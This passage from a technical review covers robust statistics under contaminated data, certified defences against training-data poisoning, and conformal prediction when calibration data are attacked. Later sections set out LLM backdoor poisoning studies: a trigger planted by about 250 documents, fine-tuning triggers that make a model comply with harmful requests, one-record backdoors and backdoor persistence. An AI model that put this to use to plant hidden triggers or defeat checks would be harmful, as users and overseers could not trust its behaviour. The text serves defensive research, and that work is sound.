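If a candidate μ is off by r, the left side exceeds 1 by order r² on clean data. Sampling error can mask an excess of order 1/√n, and bad objects can mask one of order ε. Errors r of order n^(−1/4) or √ε therefore go undetected, which gives the rate apart from the logarithmic factor.

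If σ is also unknown, the analyst must try every plausible σ and use a stricter condition that links φ(t) with φ(2t). The excess is then only of order r⁴, so the interval's length becomes n^(−1/8) + ε^(1/4)/√L for caps up to 1/3. Wang and colleagues prove that no adaptive interval can be shorter than order n^(−1/8). For a million points, n^(−1/8) is about 0.18, and halving it takes 256 times as many points. The limit gets worse when the cap exceeds 1/3, and worse again above 7/15.

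The analyst must assume the two-groups model in advance, because an interval that is valid for all Huber contamination cannot be this short, even when the bad points carry ordinary noise. The model suits accidental contamination during data collection, but not contamination by someone who submits finished records, because that person chooses the recorded values directly.

### Missing records

With missing data, the adversary can hide values but not change them. Ma and colleagues allow a share ε₁ of the values to be missing purely at random and a further share ε₂ to be missing for reasons that may depend on the value. If the analyst knows neither share, the best length for normal data with variance 1 is of order

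1/√n + log(1/(1 − ε₊))/√(max(1, log(nε₊²))), where ε₊ = ε₁ + ε₂

The analyst can see how many values are missing, so with complete data the interval's width has the classical order 1/√n. If a fixed share is missing, the order is 1/√(log n), even when those values are missing at random, because the analyst can't rule out that whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. If it does depend on the value, the order is 1/√(log n) even for someone who knows both shares, so not knowing them doesn't make the order worse.

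The interval reverses the logic used for Huber contamination. Deletion can thin out a tail but cannot add to it. If the share of all records with observed values below x exceeds p(t) plus an allowance for sampling error, then θ is at most x + t, where p(t) is the normal probability of exceeding t. The largest values give a lower limit in the same way. These limits hold for all t simultaneously, so the analyst can choose the t that gives the shortest interval. The method needs no cap and works even if most values are missing, as long as enough remain.

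If the variance is also unknown, except for an upper limit, the interval no longer shrinks when a fixed share is missing. If the shares are known, the interval does shrink, and not knowing the variance doesn't change the order of its length. Without normality, the length is of order ε₊ times the range for bounded data and √(ε₊/(1 − ε₊)) standard deviations for data with finite variance. With 5% missing, these are 0.05 of the range and 0.23 standard deviations.

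These intervals also apply when an attacker suppresses values, provided that the analyst can see the gaps. If records disappear without leaving gaps, the analyst doesn't know what share is missing.

### The rates compared

The table gives the order of the best length or diameter, with variance 1 and a fixed cap where one is needed. L is again the larger of 1 and log(nε²). The last column gives the order when the analyst doesn't know ε but the data are clean.

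| Setting | ε known | ε unknown | A million clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One normal mean | 1/√n + ε | 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) | 0.27 |
| d normal means | √(d/n) + ε | 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) | 0.47 for d = 10,000 |
| d normal means, time d^O(m) | √(d/n) + ε | as above, plus 1/√m | needs about d^m records |
| Regression, only noise corrupted | 1/(√n(1 − ε)) | 1/(√n(1 − ε)) | 0.001 |
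| Proportion near one half, k trials per record | (1/√n + ε)/√k | (1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)))/√k + 1/k | 0.04 for k = 100 |
| Two groups, σ known | 1/√n + ε/√L | n^(−1/4) + √ε/√L | 0.03 |
| Two groups, σ unknown | 1/√n + ε/√L | n^(−1/8) + ε^(1/4)/√L | 0.18 |
| Fixed share missing at random | 1/√n | 1/√(log n) | 0.27 |
| Fixed share missing, depending on the value | 1/√(log n) | 1/√(log n) | does not apply |

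### When most of the data is corrupted

No single short interval can be valid once half of the data may be bad, but *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) shows that the analyst can still reduce the possibilities to a short list. In list-decodable learning, a method may return several answers, at least one of which must be accurate.

Let s be the share of clean records. If the clean data have variance at most σ² in every direction, a polynomial-time method returns on the order of 1/s candidate means, at least one of which is within order

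σ√(log(2/s)/s)

of the true mean. This takes about d/s records. With 10% clean data, the list has about ten candidates, and the best is within about 5.5σ, ignoring constants. With 10,000 variables, a typical clean record may be 100σ from the mean, so the list contains far more information than any one record.

The list can be short because each candidate needs its own cluster of points, and there can be only about 1/s clusters that each contain a share s of the data. Bad points that resemble the clean ones can shift the answer only a little. Those that would shift it a lot must lie elsewhere, where they form a separate cluster. However, the error doesn't vanish as data accumulate. Charikar and colleagues prove that it is at least of order σ√(log(1/s)), even for normally distributed data.

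The corresponding confidence set is a union of balls around the candidates, or a union of intervals in one dimension. Suppose at least 30% of a large sample is clean and normal with variance 1. The sample consists of three normal clusters, with 40% of the points around 0, 30% around 8 and 30% around 15. A single valid interval has to be about 15 long. Three short intervals around the centres give the same coverage and exclude most of the values between them. The analyst still has to assume a lower limit on s, which is the same as a cap on ε.

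### Choosing with trusted records

A few records that the attacker could not have altered can show which candidate is correct. Charikar and colleagues call this setting the semi-verified model, and note that on the order of log M trusted records should be enough to choose among M candidates.

To compare two candidates, the analyst projects the trusted records onto the line joining them and checks which candidate the average is closer to. Suppose the trusted records are normal, one candidate is the true mean, and the other is a distance D away. With k trusted records, the average is closer to the wrong candidate with probability at most exp(−kD²/(8σ²)). Because this bound falls exponentially in k, the number of records needed to rule out M rivals grows in proportion to log M. With ten candidates at least 2σ apart, 11 trusted records identify the right one with 95% probability. In practice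 even the best candidate is only near the true mean, so the comparison is reliable only between candidates whose separation is much larger than the best candidate's error.

The untrusted data produce the candidates, and the analyst uses the 11 trusted records only to choose between them. The number of variables doesn't affect this choice, because each comparison takes place along one line. Estimating 10,000 means from the trusted records alone would give an error of about 30σ.

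The connection also works in reverse. If k trusted records are enough to find the answer, an analyst who has no trusted records can draw random groups of k from the untrusted data and compute an answer from each group. A group is entirely clean with probability about s^k, so a list of order (1/s)^k answers should include a good one. If 10% of the data is clean and k = 2, the list has on the order of 100 answers.

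For losses that depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs, Charikar and colleagues use the untrusted data to confine the model's parameters to a small ellipsoid. They show that one trusted record is then enough to select parameters whose loss on that type of record is close to the best possible. The bound is proportional to 1/√s, whereas without the untrusted data it would be proportional to √d. It can still be too loose to help. In their linear classification example, a model that ignores the inputs does at least as well as the corresponding bound for the ellipsoid.

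For a single mean, it can be better to use only the trusted records. The classical 95% interval from 230 trusted records with variance 1 is 0.26 long, the same as the median interval from a million untrusted records with a 5% cap. The classical interval needs no assumption about ε, but someone has to make sure that the 230 records are clean and representative.

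## What can be guaranteed about a trained neural network?

The error bounds for means and regression don't carry over to deep networks, so most provable guarantees for networks concern their outputs instead of their weights. For a given input, the analyst computes a certified radius, a number of training records an adversary could change without changing the model's answer to that input.

### Certification by partition

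The most successful method limits how many models a single record can influence. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe it for classifiers:

1. Compute a hash of each training record, a number that depends only on the record's own contents, and use it to assign the record to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with a fixed random seed and the records in sorted order, so that the same part always produces the same model.
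3. To classify an input, let all k models vote and return the class with the most votes, settling ties by a fixed rule.

If the analyst instead dealt out the records in order of arrival, one inserted record would push all the later ones into different parts, and every model could change. With a hash, an inserted or deleted record changes only one part. At worst, the model trained on that part switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up. The winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the gap between them shrinks by 2. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the certified radius is

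(a − b)/2

rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, the analyst first subtracts 1 from the gap.

Suppose that 1,000 models vote, with 620 for one class, 240 for the next and 140 for others. The gap is 380, and switching 190 votes from the leading class to the runner-up would tie them at 430. The radius is therefore 190, or 189 if the runner-up wins ties. Overwriting a record counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different part. A radius of 190 therefore covers 95 overwritten records.

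The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of the data, and it holds even if the adversary knows everything about the data and the training. The guarantee is also certain, unlike a 95% interval. It applies to any two data sets that differ by no more than the radius, so the analyst can compute it from data that may already be poisoned. If an attacker inserted at most 189 records, the clean data would have produced the same answer. The analyst still has to assume a limit on the number of bad records, much as an interval requires a cap on their fraction.

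A prediction with a large radius can still be wrong, so Levine and Feizi report certified accuracy. This is the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the assumed attack.

### What the vote costs

The radius can't exceed k/2, so a large radius needs many parts, but each model is then trained on less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The median radius is the attack size at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

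| Data set | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 77% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 56% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 44.5% | none | 5 hours |
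| Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 74% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

Digits are easy enough that a model can learn something from 20 examples, so the vote tolerates hundreds of bad records and loses little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a single network trained on all the images routinely exceeds 90% accuracy. Splitting the images into even 50 parts lowers that by over 20 percentage points and protects the median image against only nine insertions or deletions. The k models can train in parallel, so training is less of an obstacle than it appears from the table, but the user has to store all of them and run each one for every answer.

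Accuracy drops much less if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the images without their labels, and use labels only from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median radius of 392 label flips.

Better voting schemes can enlarge the certified radius, but probably not by much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each record to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner needs m clean records to predict an input correctly, no method can tolerate more than about N/m bad records in a training set of N. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with that learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible,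 and larger gains would have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

The certificates may still understate how well the vote resists an actual attack. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that they assume a single bad record can control the model trained on its part of the data. Certified accuracy also lets the attacker choose a new set of bad records for each test input, whereas an attacker who wants to lower average accuracy must use one set for all inputs. For label poisoning, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) avoids the first assumption by using each model's internals to calculate how much flipped labels can affect it.

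### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of a random procedure. Its purpose is to hide whether a person's record is in the data, but a model that hardly depends on any single record is also hard to poison. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. For any two data sets A and B that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes,

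P(outcome from A is in S) ≤ e^γ × P(outcome from B is in S) + δ

The privacy parameter γ, usually written ε, is unrelated to the corrupted fraction. The most common way to train a network privately is DP-SGD. At each step, it draws a random subset of the records, caps the size of each record's gradient, and adds random noise to the sum of the capped gradients.

Applying the definition r times bounds the influence of any group of r records. Take δ = 0, and suppose that, over many training runs, the model gives an input its leading class with probability 0.90 and the runner-up with probability 0.05. After r changes to the data, the first probability is at least 0.90e^(−rγ) and the second at most 0.05e^(rγ). The leading class therefore stays ahead as long as

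r < log(0.90/0.05)/(2γ) ≈ 1.45/γ

This gives a radius of 14 records for γ = 0.1, but only one record for γ = 1. Private training of image classifiers usually uses a γ of 1 or more, because a smaller value requires noise that greatly reduces accuracy.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gets larger radii by analysing r additions and removals together and by using the whole trade-off between γ and δ instead of one pair of values. The method also works when the analyst adds noise to the test input, so it covers an attacker who alters both the training data and the input. The paper also corrects an earlier analysis, which did not account for the fact that r bad records can affect each training step r times as much as one.

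The guarantee applies to the most likely answer over random training runs, so the analyst has to train many models to estimate the probabilities. A single network trained with DP-SGD has no such guarantee. The experiments cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Bounding every reachable set of weights

Both of these methods change how the model is trained. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify one network trained in the ordinary way by keeping track of every value that an attack could give each weight:

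1. Start with the initial weights, which the attacker can't affect.
2. At each training step, compute a lower and an upper bound on every record's gradient, for all weights the attacker could have produced by then.
3. Assume that up to n records in the batch are bad, and pick the ones that could move each weight furthest.
4. Widen the range for each weight accordingly, and go on to the next step.

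After training, the analyst bounds the network's output over all weights within the final ranges. If the predicted class is the same for all these weights, no permitted attack could have changed the prediction. The calculation typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. If the attacker may insert arbitrary records, training must also cap the size of each gradient, because otherwise one record could change a weight by any amount.

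The ranges widen quickly. Suppose each batch has 10,000 records, up to 100 of them bad, gradients are capped at 1, and the learning rate is 0.02. Replacing the bad records changes the average gradient by up to 2 × 100/10,000 = 0.02, and a weight by up to 0.0004 per step. Over 1,000 steps, these changes can total 0.4 in either direction, more than the size of many weights in a trained network. The true ranges are wider still, because uncertainty about the weights makes the next gradients uncertain too.

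The bounds are also looser than necessary. They assume the attacker can pick a different worst set of records for each weight, which no real attack can do, and they tend to weaken exponentially with the network's depth. Useful guarantees therefore often require large batches and short training.

Sosnin and colleagues tested small networks, or fine-tuned only the last layers of larger ones. In one test, they added a new class of retinal scans to a pre-trained classifier, with 3,000 of the new scans in each batch. About 600 of those could have wrong labels before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the model without fine-tuning. On MNIST with flipped labels, partition voting did better than their method at every attack size, although it needed 3,000 models.

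The later *Abstract Gradient Training* applies the same weight bounds to removing people's data from a trained model and to adding less noise in private prediction.

### The largest certified models

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) applied partition voting to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, with the images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The largest models certified as of 2026 appear to be the language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026), which have 1 to 4 billion parameters. Their certificates cover only fine-tuning.

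A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The models therefore vote on each token before generating the next, and the radius of a passage is the smallest radius among its tokens.

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish between changing an answer at all and producing one specific harmful answer. The second usually takes more bad records. In the vote of 620 to 240, about 190 switched votes can change the result. To make an answer with no votes win, the attacker has to move about 310 votes from the leader to it.

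In their largest experiment, they split 50,000 examples of an assistant calling software tools into 500 parts of 100 each, and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each part. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a particular wrong call. That is almost the maximum for 500 parts, so the models must have been nearly unanimous. Starting from the same pre-trained model, which the certificate assumes is clean, helps them agree.

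The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when one GPU ran its models in turn. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

The certificates were much weaker for models fine-tuned on human preferences between pairs of answers. With 20 parts, the ensemble could guarantee on average only about the first six tokens of a response against one changed record, and less than one token against nine. Ghitu and Wicker conclude that this kind of training is less secure than ordinary fine-tuning. But the largest possible radius is 10 with 20 parts and 250 with 500, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

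In practice, the ensembles resisted attacks far larger than their certificates covered. When 10% of the preference data was corrupted, an existing attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model but less than 6% of the time against the ensemble.

### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

Nobody has comparable certificates for pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from a huge collection of mostly public text. The evidence there comes from experimental attacks. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such experiments up to 2025, run by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

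In one study, researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here, the trigger was a phrase meant to make the model write gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model.

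A fixed number of bad points with bounded values does less harm to an average as the sample grows. Here, the same number of bad documents did similar harm at every size. A likely reason is that the additional clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't counteract the poisoned documents. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests, and mixed in examples of it complying when the trigger was present. With 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo behaved similarly. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained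 without poisoned data.

These results don't show that 250 is a universal number. Anthropic notes that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a backdoor. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

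Two studies from October 2026 show that backdoors can survive such training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, backdoors planted in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters survived several stages of clean post-training without reducing the models' abilities. The poisoned share was 0.1%, about 600 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter model, so this result doesn't test the near-constant count. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* planted backdoors during fine-tuning. Clean fine-tuning then cut their success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter model, and later reinforcement learning raised it slightly.

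### Average error and targeted failure

An error bound of order ε for a classifier limits its average error over clean inputs. If a share q of those inputs contains the trigger, failing on every one of them raises the average error by at most q. If the trigger is rare, 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens can therefore have a large effect on inputs that contain it without violating such a bound.

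Even if such a bound held for language models, it would be compatible with the experiments. Ignoring constants, a bound with ε = 0.00016% would allow one additional error in about 625,000 ordinary inputs. A model could fail every time the trigger appeared and still satisfy the bound, as long as the trigger was rarer than that. Testing the model on 100,000 ordinary prompts would probably not reveal the failure.

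Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single bad record can be enough to plant a backdoor. For example, if the clean inputs to a linear model don't vary in some direction, the clean data contain no information about the model's weight in that direction, so one bad record can determine it. This weight makes no difference to clean inputs, but the attacker can later control the model's answer by adding a large enough component in that direction to an input.

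If the clean data vary in every direction, the poisoning raises the average error by at most order 1/n. The earlier error bound for regression doesn't rule out such attacks, because it only keeps the coefficient error small, and an input far outside the usual range multiplies even a small error. If a coefficient is wrong by 0.01, the prediction is off by 0.01 for an input of 1 and by 1 for an input of 100.

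Peinemann and colleagues extend the proof to neural networks, assuming the attacker knows a little more about the model. In experiments on images, text and tables, the attack could succeed every time without a visible loss of accuracy. They didn't study whether a filter would catch the bad record. Under their theorem for linear classifiers, the record may have to be conspicuously large, although smaller ones worked in practice.

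Partition certificates cover triggers because they apply to one input at a time. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses* makes this point, on the condition that the trigger doesn't already fool a clean model. The analyst doesn't need to know the trigger, since the vote on any input gives that input's certified radius. An attacker who inserts 250 documents can affect at most 250 of the models, so an answer that would win by more than 500 votes on clean data still wins.

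For pretraining, however, this would take more than 500 models. Splitting 260 billion tokens into 1,000 parts leaves 260 million tokens for each. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, that is enough to train a model with 13 million parameters, a thousandth the size of their largest.

### Attacks on the model's stated confidence

A classifier usually reports a probability with each answer, and users may treat it as a measure of uncertainty. Poisoning can distort this probability for chosen inputs. In *Truth Serum* (2022), an attacker tries to infer from a model's confidence whether a particular record was in its training data. For one such record, the confidence was at least 99.98% whether or not the model had trained on it, so the attacker could learn almost nothing from it.

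The attacker then adds the record to the training data with a wrong label. This makes the model's confidence depend much more on whether the correctly labelled record is also in the training data. For the records that were hardest to detect, the detection rate rose from 0.1% to 43%. Although the attack targets privacy, it shows that bad training records can change the reported confidence for a single input. Such changes can also spoil methods that use the model's scores. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) notes that poisoning can make prediction sets far too large or empty.

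Attacks that alter the input after training are a different threat from corrupted training data, but they also show that accuracy and confidence can fail separately. The attacks in *Calibration Attacks* (2024) make image classifiers overconfident or underconfident without changing their answers. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that defences which protect the predicted label don't sufficiently protect the confidence. In *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026), models that chose actions from manipulated pages were right 37% of the time under one type of attack, with an average confidence of 76%. Their confidence matched their accuracy much better on clean pages.

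Checking a model's confidence against its accuracy on clean held-out data doesn't rule out a backdoor. If the trigger never appears in those data, the model can pass the check and still be confidently wrong whenever the trigger appears.

Partition voting gives a confidence measure that an attacker can shift only by a known amount. Each inserted or deleted record changes at most one vote, so it moves a class's share of the k votes by at most 1/k. If a class has 620 of 1,000 votes, its share stays between 57% and 67% after 50 insertions or deletions.

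The share of votes a class receives isn't the probability that the class is correct. In the MNIST experiment with 3,000 parts, the correct class received about half of the votes on average, yet the vote picked the correct class 93% of the time. To turn vote shares into reliable probabilities or prediction sets, the analyst needs held-out data with correct labels, and an attacker may have poisoned that data too.

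## Do prediction sets keep their coverage when data is poisoned?

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into prediction sets with a chosen coverage. For a classifier the set is a list of classes, and for a regression model it is an interval. The method makes no assumptions about how the model works or the shape of the data distribution, but it needs held-out data that resemble future cases.

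### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction:

1. Train a model on one part of the data and set aside n other records for calibration.
2. Choose a score that measures how badly a label y fits the model's prediction for an input x. In regression, the usual score is the distance between y and the prediction.
3. Compute the score of every calibration record with its recorded label, and sort the n scores.
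4. Use the score with rank k as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and 1 − α is the target coverage.
5. For a new input, report every label whose score is at most the threshold. In regression, this gives the interval from the prediction minus the threshold to the prediction plus the threshold.

With 999 calibration records and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score.

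The proof of coverage assumes that the calibration records and the new case are exchangeable. It uses this assumption once, to show that the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the scores are sorted together. The set contains the true label if that score is among the lowest k, which has probability k/(n + 1), or 900/1,000 in the example. Ties can only raise this probability. The result is called marginal coverage because it averages over calibration samples and new cases. Coverage can be much lower for some kinds of case than for others.

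### Poisoned training data

Poisoning only the training data leaves marginal coverage intact, because the model is fixed before calibration starts and the ranking argument holds for a bad model as well as a good one. Scholten and Günnemann point out one exception: an attacker who knows the calibration records can make the model accurate on them and inaccurate elsewhere, so that the threshold is too low.

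An attacker can usually make the sets larger. If the model's errors are normal with standard deviation 1, a 90% interval has a half-width of 1.64. If poisoning triples the errors, calibration raises the half-width to 4.93, and the interval still covers 90% of new cases.

The attacker can also choose which cases the prediction sets miss. Suppose poisoning causes the sets to miss the true label in all of a chosen 5% of cases. If the sets cover 94.7% of the other cases, overall coverage is still 90%, so a check of average coverage would not reveal the problem.

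*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack of this targeted kind. The attacker adds a limited number of records to the training data without knowing the model or the rest of the data, and chooses them using a substitute model trained on similar public data. In the main version, the attacker tries to enlarge the prediction sets of chosen cases while keeping the model's top answer correct and the true label in the set. A doctor who relies on set size to decide which scans need a second look would then check the wrong ones. The reverse version shrinks the sets to make the model look certain. Li and colleagues report that their attack changed set sizes more than ordinary poisoning attacks did, and that existing defences, many of which look for changed labels or predictions, didn't stop it.

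### Poisoned calibration data

An attacker who can alter the calibration data can lower coverage itself. Suppose the calibration records follow Huber contamination with corrupted fraction ε, while the new case is clean. The calibration records and the new case are then no longer exchangeable, but this problem is easy to work around.

Imagine for a moment that the new case came from the contaminated distribution too. It would then be exchangeable with the calibration records, so the set would cover it with probability at least 1 − α. Such a case is clean with probability 1 − ε and bad with probability ε. Let c be the coverage of clean cases. The coverage of bad cases is at most 100%, so

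1 − α ≤ (1 − ε)c + ε

and therefore

c ≥ (1 − α − ε)/(1 − ε) = 1 − α/(1 − ε)

For α = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, clean coverage is at least 0.895. Running the procedure at α(1 − ε) = 0.095 instead of 0.10 restores the full 90%. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives this bound and notes that the loss of coverage is roughly αε, much smaller than ε. The bound holds for any number of calibration records.

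The worst attack adds records that the model predicts perfectly. Their scores are zero, which makes the model look more accurate than it is and lowers the threshold. In a large sample, this attack lowers coverage to exactly the bound. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026) use it in *Split Conformal Interval Length Under Huber Contamination* to prove that any correction milder than α(1 − ε) can fail.

If the bad scores are not the worst possible, coverage depends on how they compare with the clean ones. In *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that coverage is at least 1 − α − ε(p_bad − p_clean), where p_bad and p_clean are the probabilities that a bad score and a clean score fall below the threshold. If bad scores tend to be larger than clean ones, the difference is negative, and coverage stays at or above 1 − α. They tested this with linear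 regression, changing the spread of the noise in a fraction of the records. Coverage of clean cases rose from below the target to above it at about the point where the bad records became noisier than the clean ones.

### When outliers inflate the sets

Noisy calibration records make the prediction sets larger, which preserves coverage. In the running example, if 20% of the calibration records have noise three times the usual size, the half-width grows from 1.64 to 2.37 and coverage rises to 98%.

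An adversary can do much worse with records whose scores are enormous. Zhang and colleagues work out the exact limits for a large calibration sample. The threshold is lowest when all the bad scores are zero, and highest when they all lie above every clean score that matters. It then sits at the clean quantile of level (1 − α)/(1 − ε), which reaches 100% when ε equals α. The table shows both extremes for a 90% target and normal errors with standard deviation 1:

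| Corrupted fraction | Lowest coverage | Smallest half-width | Highest coverage | Largest half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.64 | 90% | 1.64 |
| 1% | 89.9% | 1.64 | 90.9% | 1.69 |
| 5% | 89.5% | 1.62 | 94.7% | 1.94 |
| 9% | 89.0% | 1.60 | 98.9% | 2.54 |
| 10% | 88.9% | 1.59 | 100% | unbounded |

The breakdown point for the interval's length is α, so the interval is more fragile when the target coverage is higher. At 99% coverage, the interval can become unbounded if only 1% of the calibration records are bad. Calibrating separately for each group of cases, a common way to even out coverage, increases the risk. Fifty bad records are only 5% of a calibration set of 1,000, but if they all fall in a group of 100, they are half of the records used to calibrate that group.

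### Why a fraction cap costs so little here

An analyst who doesn't know the corrupted fraction ε can use its cap ε_max in the correction and run at α(1 − ε_max). With a 5% cap and clean data, this widens the interval in the example from 1.64 to 1.67, about 1.5%. For the mean of 10,000 normal values, the same cap made the interval more than eight times as long as the classical one.

A prediction interval is already wide, so a small shift matters much less for it than for a mean.

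The other reason is that the analyst doesn't have to work out which clean distribution produced the data. A confidence interval for a mean must contain every value that contamination could make look plausible. A prediction set only has to cover a given proportion of future cases, and calibration already controls that proportion for the contaminated mixture. At worst, all of the allowed misses fall on clean cases, which raises the miss rate on those cases from α to α/(1 − ε). An adaptive interval could gain at most the 1.5%, so there is little reason to look for one.

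The correction works even when most of the calibration data is corrupted. If the analyst assumes that at most 80% is corrupted and runs at α = 0.02, the prediction sets still cover 90% of clean cases. But they may be too wide to be informative, because the adversary can make the corrected interval unbounded once the true ε reaches 2%.

### When the adversary overwrites calibration records

Under replacement contamination, the adversary sees the calibration data and overwrites m of the n records. To lower coverage as much as possible, the adversary takes the m records with the largest scores and replaces them with records that the model predicts perfectly. The clean score that used to have rank k − m then has rank k and becomes the threshold. No other change to m records can push the threshold lower, so coverage is at least

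(k − m)/(n + 1)

or about 1 − α − ε. With 999 records, 50 of them overwritten, and a 90% target, this is 85%, compared with 89.5% under Huber contamination. The bound holds even if the adversary knows which case comes next, as long as the adversary can't alter that case.

The extra loss comes from the adversary's power to remove records. If the adversary sees 950 genuine calibration records and can add 50 more but cannot remove any, the same ranking argument gives a coverage guarantee of 851/951, which is again 89.5%.

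To restore 90% coverage against overwriting, the analyst uses the score with rank k + m as the threshold. In the example, this increases the half-width on clean data by a modest 19%, from 1.64 to 1.96. However, the correction also reduces the number of bad records the adversary needs to make the interval arbitrarily wide. By inserting huge scores instead of small ones, the adversary can push the corrected threshold up to the clean score with rank k + 2m. With 50 bad records, this rank is 1,000, but there are only 999 scores. At a 90% target, the analyst can therefore guarantee both coverage and a finite interval only if the adversary controls less than about 5% of the calibration data.

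### Attacks with limited changes

These bounds assume the adversary can give a bad record any score. If the adversary can make only certain changes, the analyst can compute a less cautious threshold from the data. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, consider an attacker who may flip the labels of up to m calibration records. They search all ways of changing up to m of the observed labels and use the threshold that gives the largest prediction sets. One of these changes restores the true labels, so the sets are at least as large as those from clean data.

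On CIFAR-10, one adversarial label flip lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction from 89.7% to 87.2%, and two lowered it to 85.9%. The corrected sets kept coverage at about 90% in both cases, but their average size on clean data rose from 1.41 classes to 1.58 with correction for one flip and 1.62 for two. The measured losses warrant some caution because they are larger than the ranking argument implies. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe calibration sets of 100 to 150 records, and at that size each altered record should lower coverage by at most about one percentage point.

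Randomised smoothing can protect coverage against an attacker who changes the inputs of calibration records by a limited distance. A neural network's score can jump after a tiny change to the input, so the method replaces the score with its average over many noisy copies of the input. This average changes slowly, which makes it possible to bound how far an attacker could have moved it. Using the whole distribution of the noisy scores, not just their mean, gives tighter bounds.

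At a distance of 0.12, the average prediction set contained 1.84 of the ten classes when the attacker could alter three calibration images, and 3.17 when the attacker could alter all of them. At a distance of 0.25 with every calibration image altered, it contained 7.32 classes, which gives the user very little information. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who inserts or deletes records.

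Calibration data can also come from several organisations, some of them hostile. In *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024) bound the coverage in this setting and show that it approaches the target as data accumulate. They also estimate the number of malicious participants when the analyst doesn't know it. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reviews defences against attackers who alter the new input rather than the calibration data.

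### Contamination at both stages

When an attacker reaches both the training and the calibration data, the two kinds of damage add up. Zhang and colleagues bound the effect on the length of a regression interval. If ε₁ is the corrupted fraction of the training data and ε₂ that of the calibration data, then with unlimited data the length differs from its clean value by at most

2Lε₁ + 2(1 − α)ε₂/((1 − ε₂)r)

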